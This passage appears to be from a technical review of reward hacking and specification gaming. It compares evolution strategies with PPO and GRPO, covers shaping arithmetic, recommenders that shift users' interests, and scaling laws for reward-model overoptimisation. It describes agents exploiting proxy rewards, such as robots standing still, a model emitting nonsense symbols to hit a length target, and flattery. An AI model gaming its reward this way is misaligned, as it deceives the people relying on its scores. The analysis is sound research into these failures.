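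Discounting may matter as well. OpenAI-ES adds up the whole episode, while PPO, TD3 and SAC count later rewards for less. Suppose that a Hopper can either stand still for 1,000 steps or hop at a speed worth two points a step and fall after 100 steps. Ignoring the motor costs, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Summed reward | Discounted reward (factor 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still for 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 |
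| Hops for 100 steps, then falls | 299 | 190 |

The evolution strategy would rank standing far above hopping, while a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would rank hopping above standing. The discounted learner can therefore improve a clumsy hopper into a good one, while the evolution strategy moves away from hopping. The speeds in this example are invented, but the effect of discounting doesn't depend on them. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the upright bonuses a robot misses by falling are worth at most 100 points, whereas in a plain sum they can be worth nearly 1,000.

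If this is part of the reason, the two algorithms had the same reward function but were maximising different proxy rewards. One test would be to score each copy in OpenAI-ES by its discounted return, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the robots continue to stand still.

### Staying put in Atari games

Milano and Nolfi found a similar preference for simple behaviour in two Atari games, Centipede and Breakout, after training each algorithm five times per game. In both games, OpenAI-ES moved the player to one spot and kept it there for most of the game, while PPO's players moved around. PPO's action noise rules out strategies that depend on staying in one precise position.

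OpenAI-ES stayed put in both Breakout and Centipede, but the difference in scoring meant that only the Centipede result could be considered gaming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, staying put scored less than PPO's approach of chasing the ball. OpenAI-ES had got stuck on a mediocre solution, and this wasn't gaming because the score was mediocre too. In Centipede, staying put scored more than moving around. That would please a designer who wanted points, but one who wanted a player that could aim and dodge might call it an exploit.

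### The part of a score that is luck

A score also depends on the conditions in which the agent happens to start. PPO's value function can predict a higher reward from an easy start, so a high reward there produces little or no advantage if the prediction is good. OpenAI-ES compares whole scores, so a copy that had an easy start looks better than it is.

Milano and Nolfi showed this with Slime Volley, a volleyball game in which the direction and speed of the first ball strongly affect a beginner's score. PPO quickly learned to play well, but OpenAI-ES failed. They then changed the game so that every second episode mirrored the launch of the one before, which balanced easy and hard launches without making the game easier, and OpenAI-ES learned to play. It did even better when each pair of copies of the policy, made by adding and subtracting the same noise, faced identical launches.

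The same luck affects exploits that work only from some starting positions, like the Q*bert bug, because the next round's copies may start from different positions and lose the advantage.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

The upright bonus can mislead a search because the robot collects it whether or not it goes on to walk. The reward in Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* had the same weakness. The cyclist that rode in circles kept its rewards for progress even if it never reached the goal.

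Ng, Harada and Russell introduced the remedy, potential-based shaping, in 1999 and proved that it leaves the best policies unchanged. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from situation s to situation s′, where Φ(s) is the potential of s.

To see why it works for a learner that discounts by γ, take the first two steps of an episode. The second step's reward counts for γ times as much as the first, so the extra rewards are

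γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ × (γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. This total doesn't depend on the states visited in between, and the agent can't change Φ(s₀).

The agent can still influence where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One is worth nothing but has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first brings 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the worthless ending scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors used in practice are almost always higher than that. The remedy is to set the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it and the same situation has a different potential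 when it occurs mid-episode.

### Summing a discounted shaping term

Evolutionary search usually adds up the rewards of an episode without discounting them. If a designer reuses a shaping term that contains a γ below 1, the potentials no longer cancel. Each situation between the first and the last contributes γΦ when the agent arrives and −Φ when it leaves. The sum over an episode is therefore

γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂) + … + Φ(s_N₋₁)]

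The last part depends on the whole route. Positive potentials lower a candidate's fitness for every step it spends in a promising situation, and negative potentials raise it for every step spent in a bad one.

For example, a robot might start 10 metres from a target. Reaching the target earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise runs for 1,000 steps. The potential is minus the distance to the target in metres, the discount factor is 0.99, and the final potential is zero, as Grześ recommends. One policy walks straight to the target in 100 steps, and the other stands still.

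The robot that stands still receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points at every step but the last. Over 999 steps this comes to 99.9, and the last step adds 10 because the potential jumps from −10 to zero. The walking robot's distances between the first and last steps add up to 495 metres, so its shaping rewards sum to 10 + 0.01 × 495 = 14.95.

| Score | Walks to the target | Stands still |
|---|---|---|
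| Discounted, without shaping | 18.5 | 0 |
| Discounted, with shaping | 28.5 | 10 |
| Summed, without shaping | 50 | 0 |
| Summed, with shaping (γ = 0.99) | 64.95 | 109.9 |
| Summed, with shaping (γ = 1) | 60 | 10 |

Shaping adds 10 points to both policies for the discounted learner, which leaves their ranking unchanged, but under the evolutionary algorithm it puts the robot that stands still well ahead of the one that does the task. If a population were split equally between these two policies, a genetic algorithm that kept the top half would discard every walker.

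Someone who knew the theorem might rule out the shaping term as a cause of the exploit and blame evolution's bias toward simple solutions, when an arithmetic error caused it.

Even adding a constant to the potentials can change which robot has the higher plain sum of rewards. Adding 10 to every potential except the final one makes the potential zero at the start and positive nearer the target. The robot that stands still then gets 0, and the walker gets 45.05. A discounted learner would rank the walker higher with or without the constant, because the constant lowers both discounted returns equally. In a plain sum, the constant subtracts a small amount for every step of an episode.

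When fitness is a plain sum, the fix is to use γ = 1 in the shaping term, as in the last row of the table, or to discount the fitness as well. In reinforcement learning, the cancellation also fails whenever the shaping term and the return use different values of γ. The theorem does not cover a fitness function that takes the highest point a robot reached rather than a sum.

### Selection for effects that the learner ignores

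Changing only how training is organised can also change which consequences of a behaviour affect the outcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, take the example of a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The designers want it to improve only by learning what users like, but it can also improve by changing who uses the service, or what they are interested in, so that users become easier to predict.

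A learner that updates on its current errors has no reason to pursue the second, because the benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues asked what happens if such learners train inside an evolutionary loop. They used population-based training (PBT), which works like this:

1. Several learners train in parallel by gradient descent for a fixed interval.
2. The algorithm measures their performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their parameters and their training settings.
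3. It makes random changes to the training settings, such as the learning rate, and the next interval begins.

If a learner's earlier action has made its current inputs easier, the learner performs better and is more likely to be copied. Population-based training can therefore select for effects on future inputs, even though no gradient update rewards those effects.

The first experiment was a prediction task with two random numbers, each averaging zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness from the other at the next step. This makes the current prediction worse and a later one easier. The second was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

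| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting now earns half a point more than cooperating. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 at every step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The inner learner was a simple policy gradient method with a discount factor of zero, which means it counts only the immediate reward and so should defect. The researchers also wanted it to defect, because cooperating here stands for giving up performance now to improve one's future inputs.

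In both experiments, the learners almost never sacrificed present performance without PBT but often did with it, especially when populations were large and copying was frequent. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population makes it more likely that at least one learner cooperates by luck, and more frequent copying gives selection more opportunities to spread cooperation.

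PBT had this effect even when it copied learners after every step, which leaves no time for cooperation to raise a later reward within the same interval. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so probably has a good score. To separate the two effects, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used reinforcement learning. That loop also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

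This behaviour doesn't require an evolutionary outer loop, or any outer loop at all. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions with some care to get this result. Without those conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

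### The news recommender and context swapping

The third experiment simulated the news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topic of whichever article the system put at the top. They also became more loyal to the service if that article interested them more, so the mix of users changed over time. Each of twenty learners served its own copy of this population. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without, using matching random seeds.

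Here PBT only copied the learners with the most accurate predictions over the least accurate ones every ten steps. It didn't adjust any training settings, so it amounted to plain selection on top of gradient descent. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type.

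A faster learner might change its users more simply because it is better at its job, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two set-ups at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, users changed more under PBT than under the other set-up, but at low accuracy they changed less. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the opportunity. But users who have become more alike are easier to predict, so changes in the users themselves raise accuracy. Comparing the set-ups at equal accuracy therefore can't fully separate a learner's skill from its influence on users.

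The environment was also built for the experiment. Its users change regardless of which algorithm serves them, and PBT made greater use of an opportunity that the designers had built in. The results held in other settings only if users started out fairly evenly spread across types and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it operates in a real news service.

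Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy they call context swapping, in which the learners rotate to another copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the inputs of whichever learner comes next and gains nothing over its rivals. In the prediction task and the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without PBT, though cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and copying after every step. It also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in every run.

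In the news service, context swapping had no significant effect on how much PBT changed the users, and mostly made the learners without PBT learn more slowly. According to Krueger and colleagues, this is probably because users in different copies develop different preferences. If one population prefers politics and another prefers sport, a learner that has adapted to the first is badly prepared for the second.

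## The argument that evolution strategies are harder to hack

Qiu and colleagues argue that, for language models, evolution strategies (ES) are harder to mislead than policy gradients. In one of their experiments, GRPO sometimes exploited the reward, while they saw no such behaviour from their ES. Their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the method's advantages. However, the robots that stood still under OpenAI-ES suggest that an evolution strategy can be easier to mislead than a policy gradient.

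Their explanation has three premises:

1. An evolution strategy maximises the average reward of a cloud of slightly different models, whereas reinforcement learning maximises the reward of a single model.
2. A model that exploits the reward usually has poor neighbours, so the average around it is low.
3. Reinforcement learning adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to come across a token that exploits the reward. An evolution strategy adds noise only once, before the answer begins.

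Qiu and colleagues assert that small changes to the parameters of a model that exploits the reward will usually lower its score, but they don't measure this. They also acknowledge that their wider hypothesis, that parameter noise smooths out a jagged reward, still lacks direct evidence.

### Averaging over a cloud of models

The claim about averages comes from the 2017 paper in which Lehman and colleagues objected to treating evolution strategies as ordinary finite differences. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, write it out for language models. If F(θ) is the expected reward of a model with parameters θ, GRPO tries to maximise F(θ) itself. An evolution strategy tries to maximise

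F_σ(θ) = the average of F(θ + σε) over random noise ε

The noise level σ is fixed, so the search can move the centre of the cloud of perturbed models but can't shrink it. GRPO also averages, but over different answers from one model rather than different models.

Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial landscapes with two parameters. In one, a path of rising reward steadily narrows. Finite differences followed it to the end, but an evolution strategy with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because further along too many of its samples would have fallen off the path. If the narrow end had been an exploit, the evolution strategy would have missed it.

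Two other landscapes are less reassuring. In one, a stretch of zero reward separates the starting point from a better region. Plain finite differences couldn't cross it, but a cloud with σ = 0.18 was wide enough for some of its copies to land in the better region, so it moved there. An evolution strategy could reach an exploit in the same way. The other landscape is shaped like a donut, with high reward on the ring and none in the hole. A wide cloud settled with its centre in the hole because enough of its copies landed on the ring to give a good average. People normally use the model at the centre after training, so a high average doesn't guarantee that this model behaves well or even earns much reward.

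Lehman and colleagues then trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to control a simulated humanoid. They trained ten networks each with an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and the policy gradient method TRPO, all to roughly the same reward. They added noise to each network 1,000 times and compared the median reward with the original. The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their reward than the others. Those from the genetic algorithm kept the least, even when the noise added to them was about a ninth as large. The argument about averages therefore doesn't extend to genetic algorithms, which select individual networks and never directly reward them for having neighbours that also perform well.

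None of this work concerned reward hacking. Lehman and colleagues showed that an evolution strategy favours parameters that still perform well when noise is added to them, but left open whether this brings any other kind of robustness. This preference protects against exploits only if the noise disrupts exploits more than it disrupts intended behaviour.

### Narrow and wide exploits

A model with one parameter is enough to show how much depends on width. Suppose that the reward has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w, where the width is the standard deviation of the bell curve. Averaging over noise with standard deviation s turns it into a wider bell curve, of width √(w² + s²). The area under the curve stays the same, so the height falls to

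h × w / √(w² + s²)

The table applies this to three invented peaks, with s = 0.2.

| Peak | Height | Width | Height after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest behaviour | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Narrow exploit | 2 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Wider exploit | 2 | 0.3 | 1.66 |

Both exploits give twice the reward of honest behaviour. Averaging removes the narrow exploit's advantage, but the wider one still scores well above honest behaviour. With these numbers, an exploit of height 2 beats honest behaviour once its width exceeds about 0.11, a little more than half the noise. A very narrow exploit can also win if its reward is high enough; at a width of 0.05, it needs a height of just over 4.

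Adding parameters strengthens Qiu and colleagues' argument, because averaging lowers a peak again for each direction in which it is narrow. If the wider exploit has a width of 0.3 in all directions and the honest peak has a width of 1, then with four parameters the exploit is still higher after averaging, but with five it is lower. In a network with billions of parameters, evolution strategies would not favour an exploit that was consistently narrower than honest behaviour.

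Some exploits probably survive small parameter changes better than honest behaviour does, though. A small change to the parameters of a robot that stands still is likely to leave it standing, while the same change could topple a robot that hops. Averaging rewards over such changes would then push the search towards the exploit, which may partly explain why OpenAI-ES produced so many motionless robots. (An evolution strategy also found the Q*bert bug.) Flattery in a language model may be similarly robust, since a model can flatter in many different words, and small changes to its parameters are unlikely to stop it.

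### How far the noise reaches in a language model

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of the cloud's size. Hoy, Wang and Pan fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model both with GRPO and with the same type of evolution strategy as Qiu and colleagues. With σ = 0.0015, each noisy copy lies about 95 units from the centre (0.0015 × √4,000,000,000). GRPO moved the model only 1.00 unit in total while learning Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target.

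Despite the cloud's size, a copy typically moves only 0.0015 units along any single direction, such as the one GRPO took, because the noise is spread over four billion directions. Suppose an exploit lay in that direction and was 0.01 units wide, or 1% of the distance GRPO travelled. Averaging would lower the exploit's peak by about 1%. The exploit would have to be equally narrow in about 60 directions at once to lose half its height.

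The noise an evolution strategy adds can disrupt an exploit that depends on many precise settings, but it has almost no effect on one that depends on a few. Researchers could test which kind real exploits are by adding this noise to copies of a model that already hacks its reward and counting how often the copies still hack. The GRPO models that hacked their reward in Qiu and colleagues' experiment would be good candidates.

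The update rule also offers some protection. If one copy out of 30 finds an exploit and the other 29 all earn the same lower reward, normalisation gives that copy a score of √29, or about 5.4, however large the exploit's reward is. Qiu and colleagues set the learning rate to half of σ in this experiment, so the copy moves the centre only about 9% of the way towards itself. The next round draws new noise, and the centre keeps moving that way only if some of the new copies find the exploit again. They would usually miss a narrow exploit, but more of them would find a wide one each round.

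### Randomness at every token

Suppose a model gives an exploitative token a probability of one in a thousand at every position. A 200-token answer then has an 18% chance of containing it, and if GRPO samples 30 answers to a question, at least one will almost certainly contain it. Qiu and colleagues' evolution strategy doesn't sample tokens during training, so the exploit appears only if the parameter noise makes that token the top choice of a perturbed copy of the model at some position.

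The comparison reverses for exploits that need several unusual tokens together. Five specific tokens in a row, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would come up about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A change to the parameters could make all five likely at once. Similarly, the noise in PPO's actions kept its robots from holding a pose that robots trained with OpenAI-ES could hold for a whole episode. Token noise may therefore change which exploits a search finds without making exploits more common overall.

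Either family of methods can also use both kinds of noise. An evolution strategy could sample its answers, and Lehman and colleagues mention existing work that adds parameter noise to policy gradients. If token noise turned out to be the main cause of hacking, one could remove most of it without switching to evolution.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues' evidence on hacking comes from fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, to give short answers. For each question they had a shortest correct answer, and the reward depended only on length in characters:

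R = −|length of the model's answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

Answering "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" earns the maximum reward of zero, but so does answering "Tokyo" or any other string of five symbols. The training set consisted of two questions, a simple sum and a question about whether penguins can fly. For testing, each trained model gave 20 sampled answers to each of eight other questions. GRPO and the evolution strategy both ran for 1,000 rounds and generated 30 answers per question in each round. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds.

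Qiu and colleagues tried eleven weights (β), from 0 to 1, for the KL penalty in GRPO. At β = 0 and β = 0.01, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by giving short answers made up of nonsensical symbols. Larger weights prevented this. They report no hacking from the evolution strategy, which had no KL penalty.

The table shows the settings whose mean reward exceeded 0.85, with standard deviations across runs. The rewards are rescaled so that 1 means exactly the right length and 0 means 2,000 characters off.

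| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

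The evolution strategy with σ = 0.0015 earned about as much reward as the best GRPO setting, with roughly half the KL divergence. Its results also varied far less between runs, so someone who can do only one training run has a better idea of what to expect.

Neither method's average reward came close to the maximum. A score of 0.919 means that answers missed the target length by about 160 characters on average. Most of the evolution strategy's rewards were near 1, so some answers must have been much too long.

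### The hacked runs that the averages leave out

Qiu and colleagues excluded the GRPO models that hacked the reward from these averages and don't say how many there were. However, the table gives a standard deviation for each of the two settings with hacking, which requires at least two remaining runs, so at most two of the four runs in each setting can have hacked. At most four of the eight GRPO runs with little or no penalty therefore hacked, compared with none of the eight ES runs in the table. Even this largest possible difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test gives 8%). With no hacking in eight runs, the true hacking rate for ES could still be as high as 31%.

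Leaving out the hacked models also makes the KL figures hard to interpret. GRPO's divergence was lower with no penalty (0.861) than with a penalty of 0.0167 (1.591), even though a penalty should reduce it. If the hacked models had moved furthest from the original, excluding them would produce this pattern. Chance could also explain it, since the runs varied so much.

Nonsensical symbols are only the most obvious way to game this reward. A model that answered "8" to all eight test questions would score 0.999, more than any setting in the table. The test questions have known answers, so the share of correct answers could have served as a simple hidden score, but the table gives KL divergence instead. Qiu and colleagues say KL divergence correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions. It can't replace a count of wrong answers, though, because a short answer in ordinary words can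 be wrong without looking like a hack.

The reward also limits what the experiment can show. A correct short answer and a string of symbols of the same length earn the same reward, so the exploit never earns more than perfect honest behaviour. In the example with bell-shaped peaks, both peaks would start at the same height, and the wider one would be higher after any amount of averaging. The results therefore can't show whether an evolution strategy would resist an exploit that earns twice as much reward as honest work.

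Averaging over a cloud may not be why the evolution strategy gave no nonsense answers. GRPO also sampled its training answers, whereas the evolution strategy didn't. Running the evolution strategy with sampled answers would help to separate the two explanations. Another test is to shrink the cloud by lowering σ, which should lead to more hacking if averaging prevents it. Qiu and colleagues tried σ = 0.0005, but that setting is missing from the table, presumably because its reward was too low. They also reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ, so the absence of hacking there could mean that the model had learned less.

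GRPO had a similar trade-off. Its reward exceeded 0.85 at the highest learning rate tested. At the two lowest learning rates, its reward stayed close to the original model's, whatever the KL penalty. The settings that led to hacking were among those that optimised the reward most strongly.

### Does an evolution strategy damage the rest of the model?

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that an evolution strategy can make a model worse at tasks it isn't being trained on, although the low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment had suggested that the method changes a model only slightly. They used Qiu and colleagues' code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown. Its accuracy on Countdown levelled off after about 200 rounds, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated common-sense test, kept falling,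 ending about 10% below its best. With GRPO, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed stable. The evolution strategy also moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did.

Abdi and colleagues checked forgetting in only one model, with one training task and one unrelated test. They also compared accuracy across four tasks and two models, and GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons. In Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments, the evolution strategy had won every time. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in GRPO code, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement. The same differences could affect how often GRPO hacks a reward, so it matters more that no second team has reported results on hacking.

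Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in succession, without a KL penalty for either method. The evolution strategy's total change was 87 to 107 times as long as GRPO's. The effects on two unrelated tests were mixed:

| Test | Original model | After ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

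Hoy and colleagues also measured how much each stage of training changed the model's answers on the other three tasks. The average KL divergence on those tasks was 0.53 times the divergence on the task in training for the evolution strategy, and 0.23 times for GRPO. The evolution strategy's ratio varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so the size of the difference is uncertain. On the first task alone, the evolution strategy changed the model's answers less than GRPO did, in line with Qiu and colleagues' result, but this advantage disappeared once training moved on to other tasks.

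Ba and colleagues then challenged the idea that moving a model's parameters a long way must cause forgetting. Their evolution strategy moved the parameters of four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their performance on unrelated tests. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how often at least one of 32 answers to a question was correct on five other tests. For all three models, the average rate rose under the evolution strategy and fell under GRPO. They could also undo most of the small parameter changes without losing much accuracy on the trained task.

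In their view, the model in Abdi and colleagues' experiment had overfitted to a small training set. Abdi and colleagues used only 200 training examples per task, as did Hoy and colleagues, which fits this explanation. But the studies also differ in their training tasks and unrelated tests, so the cause remains unclear. Forgetting is evidently a risk with evolution strategies, but not inevitable.

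Ba and colleagues' main finding may have more to do with gaming. GRPO tends to concentrate its probability on fewer kinds of answer as it trains, and their evolution strategy did so much less. The figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over six tests, show the trade-off:

| Model | One answer correct | At least one of 32 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| After GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
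| After ES | 45.9% | 80.4% |

A search that keeps a variety of answers might take longer to settle on an exploit than one that narrows quickly, because it retains alternatives that don't exploit the reward. This is a conjecture, as the experiment measured correct answers rather than exploits. The evolution strategy also improved single answers less than GRPO did, and a method that optimises less has less opportunity to exploit its reward.

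### Why drift is not gaming

The distance a model's parameters travel says very little about whether the model games its reward. Hoy and colleagues show that most of an evolution strategy's movement is a random walk. Almost all directions in parameter space have little effect on the reward, so the noise there doesn't average out to exactly zero, and the remainder builds up round after round. The expected squared length of the total change is

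α² × d × T / N

where α is the learning rate, d the number of parameters, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies in each round. Putting in their settings (a learning rate of 0.00075, four billion parameters, 100 rounds and 30 copies) gives a length of 87. They measured 87.28 after the first task. For 400 rounds the formula gives 173, and they measured 173.00 after the fourth.

The reward does not appear in this formula, so an evolution strategy given random rewards would move just as far without learning or exploiting anything. The 1,000-fold difference in distance that Abdi and colleagues found is therefore no evidence that evolution strategies hack more than GRPO.

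KL divergence is a better measure of behaviour because it compares the models' answers instead of their parameters, but it still can't distinguish exploits from real improvements. If the original model flatters the user in half of its answers and training makes it flatter every time, with no other change, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7. If training instead makes the model always use a correct method that it originally used once in a thousand answers, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9, which is about ten times larger for the useful change than for the harmful one.

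Forgetting also differs from gaming because it normally earns no reward. Losing general knowledge doesn't raise a model's score on Countdown, and it can happen as a side effect of training even when the model solves every puzzle without gaming the reward. The conciseness task is unusual because its reward doesn't depend on the content of answers. A model that had forgotten every fact could still earn the full reward for length, so damage to the model and gaming of the reward could look the same in that experiment.

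The direction in which a model's parameters move during training may be more informative than the distance they move. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) compared reinforcement learning runs that hacked with runs that didn't. The main directions of the parameter updates changed much more in the runs that hacked. Restricting updates to the directions of a clean run delayed the hacking. Applying this to an evolution strategy would be harder, since a random walk accounts for most of its movement.

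### A direct test

Studies by Abdi, Hoy, Ba and their colleagues set out to compare accuracy and side effects, not gaming. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares an evolutionary method with reinforcement learning at finding loopholes, but that method evolves prompts rather than parameters, so it does not average over many nearby models. Qiu and colleagues' claim about hacking therefore rests mainly on one task with four runs per setting.

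A stronger test would match the two methods on starting model, KL penalty and proxy reward reached, and would use a task where an exploit earns more reward than the intended solution. Both methods would sample their answers, and the researchers would report a hidden score for every run, including those that hacked. They would also repeat the evolution strategy at several noise levels. If averaging over a cloud of perturbed parameters prevents hacking, narrow exploits should become more common as the noise level σ falls, while wide ones should appear at every level.

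## How gaming grows with more optimisation

A longer search may find and settle on an exploit that a shorter one misses, so the amount of gaming depends on how hard a search optimises. The hidden score often rises with the proxy reward at first, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a stage called overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in reinforcement learning with PPO and in best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

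Tracking a hidden score throughout a search would normally take a huge number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They used it to choose between answers in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward and the gold model's as the hidden score.

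One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives the winning answer for several values of n.

| n | Winning answer | Proxy reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The hidden score jumps around for a single question, but averaged over many questions it follows a smooth curve. The gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, though few people would prefer it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

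### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. With scores shifted so that the initial model averages zero, these curves fitted the hidden score R:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and also depend on the proxy. A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, which is zero when ln d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

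d = e^(a/b − 1)

and its height is b times that distance.

The curves also differ in how quickly the gains disappear after the peak. Best-of-n falls back to the initial model's score at d = a/b, which is twice the distance at its peak and so four times the KL divergence there. Reinforcement learning falls back to that score at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance at its peak and 7.4 times the KL divergence. These ratios hold for any positive values of a and b.

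Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the curve still fitted. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails for very small changes, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so the hidden score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made little difference to overoptimisation. The larger policy started with a higher hidden score and gained less from optimisation, but its hidden score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

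### Why the hidden score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose that the proxy reward is the hidden score plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves. If an answer's proxy reward is x points above average, its hidden score is on average

x × V / (V + E)

points above average, where V is the variance of the hidden score and E is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The hidden score then rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never turns down.

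Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation in their survey. This explanation doesn't depend on the search algorithm, so an evolutionary search that moved far enough from the proxy's training data should have the same problem.

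### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence for best-of-n from a standard formula:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). For n = 1,000 it gives 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.0. Doubling n adds slightly less than 0.7 nats.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the model's answers that have a lower proxy reward than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over best-of-n draws, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

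The derivation treats every draw as a different answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, not its exact value. In their example, a model chooses between two answers with equal probability. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better answer almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16.

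The error is large when the winning answer would appear many times in n draws. It is probably small for most of Gao and colleagues' questions, since many answers were a sentence or longer, but it could be large for an agent that chooses among a few moves in a game.

### Why KL divergence is a poor common scale

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n had optimised and overoptimised more than PPO. Best-of-n only changes how often the model's existing answers appear, based only on their proxy reward. PPO changes the network itself, and each update starts where the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

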